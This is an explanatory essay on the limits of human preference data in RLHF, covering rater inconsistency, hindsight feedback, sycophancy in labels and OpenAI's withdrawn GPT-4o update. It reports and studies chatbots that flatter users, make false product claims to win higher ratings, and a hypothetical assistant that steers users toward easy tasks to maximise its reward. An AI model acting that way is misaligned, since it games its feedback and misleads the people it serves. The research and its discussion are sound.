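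A richer model could represent all these people. It could, for example, give the guesser a β of zero and add a bonus for whichever answer comes first. But developers could estimate that bonus only if the order varied in the data, and the effect of wording only if the wording varied too. Better models are therefore a good reply only if developers also collect the data that the consistency tests require.

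### Large numbers, careless raters and cost

Another reply is that errors average out over many raters. Averaging handles guessing fairly well. Suppose 60% of raters have a preference, four-fifths of them for answer A, and the other 40% guess. A wins 68% of comparisons, so the reward model still ranks A first, but by 0.75 points instead of 1.39. In *PRISM-X*, ratings, rankings and the prices people said they would pay also put the four chatbots in the same order on average, despite mismatches between the three measures within individuals.

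Averaging doesn't help when everyone responds to the same wording, as with the reactor prompts, or when a model learns from one person's labels. Kirk, Liu and colleagues found that people rated a chatbot trained to adapt to their own past ratings only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than one trained on everyone's. Unstable ratings could be one reason for the small difference, though the study didn't test this.

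A simpler explanation for inconsistency is that raters don't pay attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with content and wording. The students who reversed their preferences with real money at stake are stronger evidence against inattention, since the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers. People can also be consistent on other kinds of questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were, then judged some pairs again after a substantial delay. Their scores moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. Still, when someone scores a greeting 10 and then 100, carelessness seems at least as likely as the lack of an attitude.

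Cost need not prevent researchers from repeating items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. But they say that judging an individual rater takes at least 15 to 20 repeated items, which at 5% means 300 to 400 labels from that person. PRISM participants gave about 46 ratings each, enough for only two repeats at that rate. Researchers could use repeats in a dataset like that to find questions with unstable answers, but they couldn't tell which raters were inconsistent.

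### Raters who read "helpful" differently

Consistency tests can't detect a rater who understands the question differently from everyone else. In the rental contract example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean accurate and pick the answer with the right notice period. Another may take it to mean supportive and pick the friendly answer with the draft letter. Each rater will repeat their choice if asked again next week, or if the answers are swapped or the prompt is reworded, so both get perfect consistency scores.

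Psychologists say a question lacks *measurement invariance* when it measures different things in different people. The resulting differences between raters look just like genuine disagreement about values, but they call for a different response. A developer who trains a separate reward model for each rater will preserve a misunderstanding that a clearer instruction could have removed.

To tell the two apart, the developer could explain what it means by "helpful" and ask again. If the raters now agree, their disagreement was probably about the word. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing raters about how they reached their answers and using a statistical method called *differential item functioning*, which identifies questions that people from different groups answer differently even though their answers to the rest of the questionnaire are similar.

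### Does filtering improve the trained system?

Nobody seems to have tested whether removing labels that fail these consistency tests produces a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave the question open. The closest newer work is *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), which estimates how reliable each rater is and gives more weight in training to comparisons where reliable raters agree. Its method measures agreement between raters, not whether one rater would give the same answer twice. It also gives less weight to controversial comparisons, where raters may have firm and opposing views.

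Filtering out raters with a high value of Ghafouri and colleagues' inconsistency ratio would remove the more lenient raters, and a chatbot trained on the remaining labels might refuse more requests. It probably wouldn't disproportionately exclude any one demographic group, because age, income, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio.

To test the filter fairly, the developer could train one reward model on all the labels and another on the filtered ones, then compare how well each predicts new choices. If those choices came only from raters who had passed the filter, the second model would have an unfair advantage. The developer could instead recruit new raters without screening them, ask each question twice, a week apart and in different words, and check which model better predicts the answers that stay the same.

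## From stated preferences to underlying values

A rater's label may fail to show what they value even when they understand the question, know the relevant facts and answer consistently. Suppose someone has quarrelled with their sister and shows a chatbot the message they want to send her. In answer A, the chatbot calls the message brave and says the sister deserves it. In answer B, it points out that one line will hurt her and suggests waiting until morning. The person sincerely prefers A and would pick it however the developer worded the question.

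A rater who preferred answer A may wish the next day that they had taken B's advice. They may also have enjoyed A's praise while believing that a good adviser shouldn't flatter people. Or they may care about both speaking plainly and keeping the peace, with no fixed rate for trading one against the other, so no single score for each answer is right. A better model of rater error doesn't solve these problems, because the rater correctly reported what they preferred at the time.

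### Approval now, regret later

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to look for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some, Claude wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among more than 500,000 interactions that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

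Users clicked thumbs up much less often than average when they seemed to have acted against their own values because of the chatbot. Some had sent a message it drafted, then wrote "it wasn't me". The rate was low partly because the classifiers often recognised these cases by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation rarely click thumbs up. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still approved more often than average, presumably because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false.

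Researchers have to ask a person twice to find out whether that person's judgment changes. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again when a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Their trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed.

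This is weak evidence of a general pattern. Trust was the only one of five reported measures to change significantly (p = 0.045), and that change would not remain significant after correcting for the five tests. The extension may also have caused some of the fall in trust, since one participant said the repeated questions made them warier of the chatbot's praise. Another participant raised their ratings of an answer after reading several papers on the subject.

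### Feedback after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting feedback only after raters have learned what the advice led to. A rating at the end of a chat depends on the user's forecast of the outcome, and the chatbot can raise the rating by making that forecast rosier:

value at the end of the chat = Σ P(outcome | user's beliefs after the chat) × value of outcome

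value in hindsight = Σ P(outcome | user's decision) × value of outcome

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A purchase that meets the need is worth 1, one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the shop's chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K and the customer is 90% convinced, buying it seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the customer rates the false claim above an honest answer. The purchase is actually worth −1, so a rating given in hindsight would favor the honest answer.

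Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the team had a language model simulate them. The simulation may contain errors, but it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve its ratings by misleading the customer about the outcome.

A language model also played the customers and raters during training, producing 10,000 comparisons for each of three tasks. The team then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution, and rated the service out of 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met that requirement. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the item, which determined the regret rate. True utility runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the customer meets the requirement at a lower price.

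| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who looked only at ratings from the end of the chat would have judged the two chatbots equally good.

However, the team had assigned participants their requirements, and the worse chatbot won approval by making false claims about the products. Hindsight corrected a false belief, as more information would for raters who see only part of what happened. The experiment didn't cover a customer who gets exactly the television they asked for and later wishes they watched less television. To study that kind of regret, developers would need later ratings from people pursuing their own goals, as in the browser study but on a much larger scale. Even then, some sound advice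 would get poor ratings because bad luck led to a poor outcome.

### Enjoying flattery without endorsing it

Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, cites the economist Albert Hirschman's observation that people have preferences over their preferences, which makes preferences hard to measure. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and wish they didn't. A click records what someone wants, but not whether they wish they didn't want it.

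People's attitudes to honest chatbots may show the same split. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more than any other value they expected of AI. In their own experiment, they gave one language model different instructions and assigned each of about 400 people to one version. In a test where a user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for a strongly flattering one. Yet participants rated the accurate version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than all the others.

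Participants may have disliked the accurate version's manner more than its honesty. They never saw the accuracy test, and many of them discussed questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. Those who used the accurate version for feedback on their emails did not write detectably better emails. The survey respondents were also different people from the participants. The more flattering versions scored no higher than the ordinary one.

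*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers a clearer example of feedback that may conflict with people's own values. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side rated its answers about 9% higher for quality. They also felt more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Someone who values the relationship might not endorse that effect, even if they liked the conversation. But the experiment didn't ask participants whether they endorsed it, and some may really have been in the right.

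### How much flattery the labels reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters favored flattery in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 describe how each pair of answers differed on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

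Agreeing with someone who is right isn't flattery, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid. The paper measured how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The table gives this difference in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
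|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fairly summarises the averages, but Chatbot Arena voters showed the opposite pattern in the cases that matter most, favouring agreeable answers more when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter than when the user was right about a fact.

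The team suggests that Chatbot Arena's voters may pick whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment, a project to study diverse values, may lead people to judge more carefully. If so, how a developer asks for labels partly determines whether the labels reflect what raters like or what they endorse. The datasets also differ in their raters and topics, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

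Even a weak preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how this happens under the Bradley-Terry model. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the direction of the change depends on whether the answers the chatbot already gives tend to receive higher rewards when they endorse the user's view.

For example, suppose the chatbot starts out agreeing half the time, and raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time. At β = 1, the raters' preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. Training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model ideally multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(gap / w), where w is the weight of the penalty. At w = 0.1, the chatbot ends up agreeing 88% of the time.

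Sycophancy has sources other than human labels. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. Some forms of sycophancy increased during that training, although using the training's reward model to pick the best of several answers reduced others.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

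OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer account of the update, which added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Before the release, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured flattery, looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response and later described this as the wrong decision, writing that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

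The trial couldn't easily have caught the problem, because it judged the model by the same kind of approval that had helped to train it. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and didn't report a test of the thumbs signal alone, so we can't tell from this case how much of the flattery came from users' ratings. The company still saw value in those ratings, noting that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and said it would revise how it used feedback to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

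### Values without a common scale

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll et al., 2024) describes someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If the options were equally good, a slight improvement to one, such as an extra $100 a year in the second country, would make it the better option. If the person still can't say which is better, their preferences are *incomplete*.

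An ordinary reward model can't represent two options as incomparable. If people who find them incomparable split evenly between them, the Bradley-Terry model gives both the same score, and any improvement to one should then make it the better choice. Scoring each option separately for freedom and security avoids this problem. Suppose staying scores 5 for freedom and 1 for security, moving scores 1 and 5, and an option is better only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. Raising the security score for moving to 5.1 leaves the options incomparable, whereas adding up the scores turns a tie at 6 into a win for moving.

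Incompleteness also undermines the usual justification for a single score. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if the person can rank any two options, prefers A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, and treats gambles consistently. Lambert says in his lecture that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF.

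The chatbot doesn't have to recommend staying or going, although a defender of single scores can point out that it has to give some answer and that the person will eventually do one or the other. If the options are equally good, recommending either does no harm. If they are incomparable, the chatbot has a reason to explain what each would mean and leave the choice to the person.

### Whose judgment sets the standard

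Suppose the person who quarrelled with their sister never regrets picking answer A. On one view, answer A is then what the chatbot should have said, because people's actual preferences are the standard. People usually know their own lives better than a developer does, and nobody has authorised the developer to overrule them. Outsiders can also check what someone chose, whereas people can excuse almost any interference by claiming to know someone's "real" values. The view is weakest for people who have adapted to bad circumstances. Tan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argue that people's preferences adjust to what is available to them, so someone with few freedoms may stop wanting more.

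On another view, the standard is what people would prefer if they knew the facts and had thought carefully. We already reason this way in simple cases. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, doesn't want to drink bleach, so stopping them serves their own aims.

It is hard to decide how much to change about a person when asking what they would want if they were better informed. Correcting one false belief is a small change, but a version of the person who knew everything might want things that would suit the actual person badly. A common solution is to ask what the informed version would want for the actual person. People can also reach different conclusions after careful thought depending on which argument they hear first, so there may be no single informed preference to find.

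Behavioural economists often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to recover the consistent preferences beneath them. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this approach pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

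Correcting a person's mistakes need not produce a stable ranking of what they want, because their preferences can change without any mistake. For example, a cafeteria customer may take either cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front. Even if we corrected every error in their logic and told them everything about calories, they might still want whichever they saw first. This fits the evidence that people often construct preferences while answering questions about them.

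The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct preferences without assuming an inner agent. They can ask what someone would choose without a specific mistake, and treat the answer as evidence about what is good for that person. This works well for the television without 8K, where the customer can recognise the error, but less well for the cake, or for someone who prefers answer A in anger and answer B the next morning. A developer needs a normative assumption to call the choice made in anger the mistake, such as that calm judgments count for more. If no such assumption seems justified, the developer can treat the preference as incomplete instead of inventing a ranking.

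Tan and colleagues argue instead that values and reasons come before preferences. On their account, a person evaluates the options by concepts such as honesty or kindness, weighs these against each other where possible, and only then forms a preference. The best argument for this view is that the reasons behind a preference affect what a person prefers in new cases. Two raters may both pick the short, correct answer about a tenant's notice period, one because it is correct and the other because it is short. Their labels are identical, but they will disagree when choosing between a long, correct answer and a short, wrong one.

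More varied comparisons would separate the two raters, but a developer who knows their reasons needs fewer comparisons and has a better idea of which ones to collect.

### The argument of "Beyond Preferences"

Tan and colleagues reject four theses that they find throughout AI alignment research.

| Thesis | Main objections | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People act roughly as though they were maximising a reward function | People err systematically, and some values share no scale | Model people as using limited time and thought sensibly, and allow incomplete preferences |
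| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should too | Rationality doesn't require a complete ranking, and the theory doesn't say which preferences are acceptable | Build AI tools whose preferences are complete only within a task, and systems that can reason about norms |
| An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences | Preferences change, and they depend on context and on other people | Follow the standards of a good assistant |
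| An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences | Combined labels may not track people's welfare or what is acceptable | Follow standards for each kind of system that the people affected can agree on |

They don't want developers to stop collecting comparisons. They point out that RLHF raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so the labels are evidence about those standards rather than the raters' own wishes as users. They also accept a single score for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people willingly trade cost against quality.

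Tan and colleagues worry more about assistants that work across a person's whole life. Suppose an assistant earns 9 points for helping with an easy recipe and 5 for helping with a difficult thesis chapter. If it maximises its total score, it has a reason to persuade the user to cook instead of write, because doing so gains it 4 points. An assistant with preferences within each task, but none between one set of tasks and another, would have no such reason. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into systems on a large scale.

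In their account, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user values, doesn't pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better, and sometimes puts the user's values ahead of an immediate request. For the message to the sister, such an assistant would probably point out the hurtful line and let the user decide.

Defenders of preference-based methods point out that some of the objections apply only to simple reward functions that score one step at a time. A utility function that scores whole histories can reward keeping a promise, for example. Tan and colleagues agree, but reply that such functions are harder to infer from behaviour and still rest on the assumption that a person can rank everything.

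Defenders can also appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that everyone shares the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Anyone who rejects this sum has to reject one of the theorem's premises. Tan and colleagues reject the requirement that preferences be complete, so the theorem doesn't refute their position, but it does show what that position commits them to.

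The strongest reply is that people also disagree about what makes a good assistant, and choosing between rival standards seems to require asking which one they prefer. Tan and colleagues answer that an agreement can respect individual objections that a sum of preferences could override. For instance, copyright holders could veto a system that copies their stories, even if most users would enjoy it. This difference is real, but it doesn't help a developer who has to choose when no agreement is possible. In practice, their proposals would change what raters are asked and how disagreement is handled more than how a reward model learns from labels.

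### Asking for values directly

Developers could ask people about their values directly instead of inferring them from labels. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024) developed *moral graph elicitation* for this purpose in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* A chatbot interviews people about what an AI system should pay attention to when it answers a difficult request, such as one for advice about an abortion. It then summarises each value on a card. Participants consider pairs of cards and say whether someone who moved from one value to the other would have become wiser. These judgments link the values in a graph that shows which ones participants consider wisest in each situation.

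In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive requests, about 89% of participants felt well represented by the process. A similar share considered the final graph fair even if their own value wasn't ranked highest. This is good evidence that people accept the process, but it doesn't show that a system trained on the graph would serve them better. The method also assumes that people can describe what guides them, that the interviewing chatbot doesn't attribute views to them that they don't hold, and that they mean similar things by "wiser".

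AI judges already apply written principles, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022 as Constitutional AI. Anthropic later worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to draw up a list of principles from the suggestions and votes of about 1,000 Americans. The model trained on this list showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. It performed about as well at language and mathematics, and was about as helpful and harmless.

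A principle still needs interpretation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched thousands of values for 20 that might lead an AI judge to reward flattery, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They wrote grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value, then trained a small language model on the judge's scores. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with suppressing them. This effect is modest, and the team had picked values likely to cause it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. But the result shows how a judge can take "be supportive" to mean "agree", when the people who chose the principle may have meant something else.

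A developer can also work backwards from labels to principles. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Arduin Findeis, Timo Kaufmann and colleagues have a language model suggest principles that might explain raters' choices, then keep the ones that best help a model reproduce those choices. A short list can capture much of the information in the labels. The 23 features in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* predicted 71.3% of the choices set aside for testing, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

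Such a list describes what raters rewarded, not what they endorse, and in that dataset it would include agreeing with the user. Different lists may also predict the labels equally well. If detailed answers are usually longer, for example, a list that favors detail may do as well as one that favors length. But because people can read a list, a developer could show raters the principles that explain their own choices and ask which ones they want the chatbot to follow. A rater who crossed out "agrees with me" would provide direct evidence that they like flattery without endorsing it. Even this evidence rests on the normative assumption that people are more trustworthy when they judge principles than when they judge answers.

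### When the system changes what people value

All these methods look for values that exist before the system acts, but using the system may change those values. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their emotions with an AI system became significantly more likely to choose AI over a human the next time. The early experiments offered that choice right after the conversation, so the paper also includes a month-long study of whether the change lasts.

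Suppose a user would now rate evenings with an AI companion 3 out of 10, but would rate them 9 after months of use had changed their values. A developer who counts only the later rating will favour systems that produce such changes. But if developers counted only the original values, they would also object to music lessons that teach someone to love an instrument they used to find dull. Tan and colleagues think developers need to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and admit that it isn't obvious how. Asking users whether they welcome the change would help if they have only learned something new, but if the system has changed their standards, they will judge the change by the new ones.
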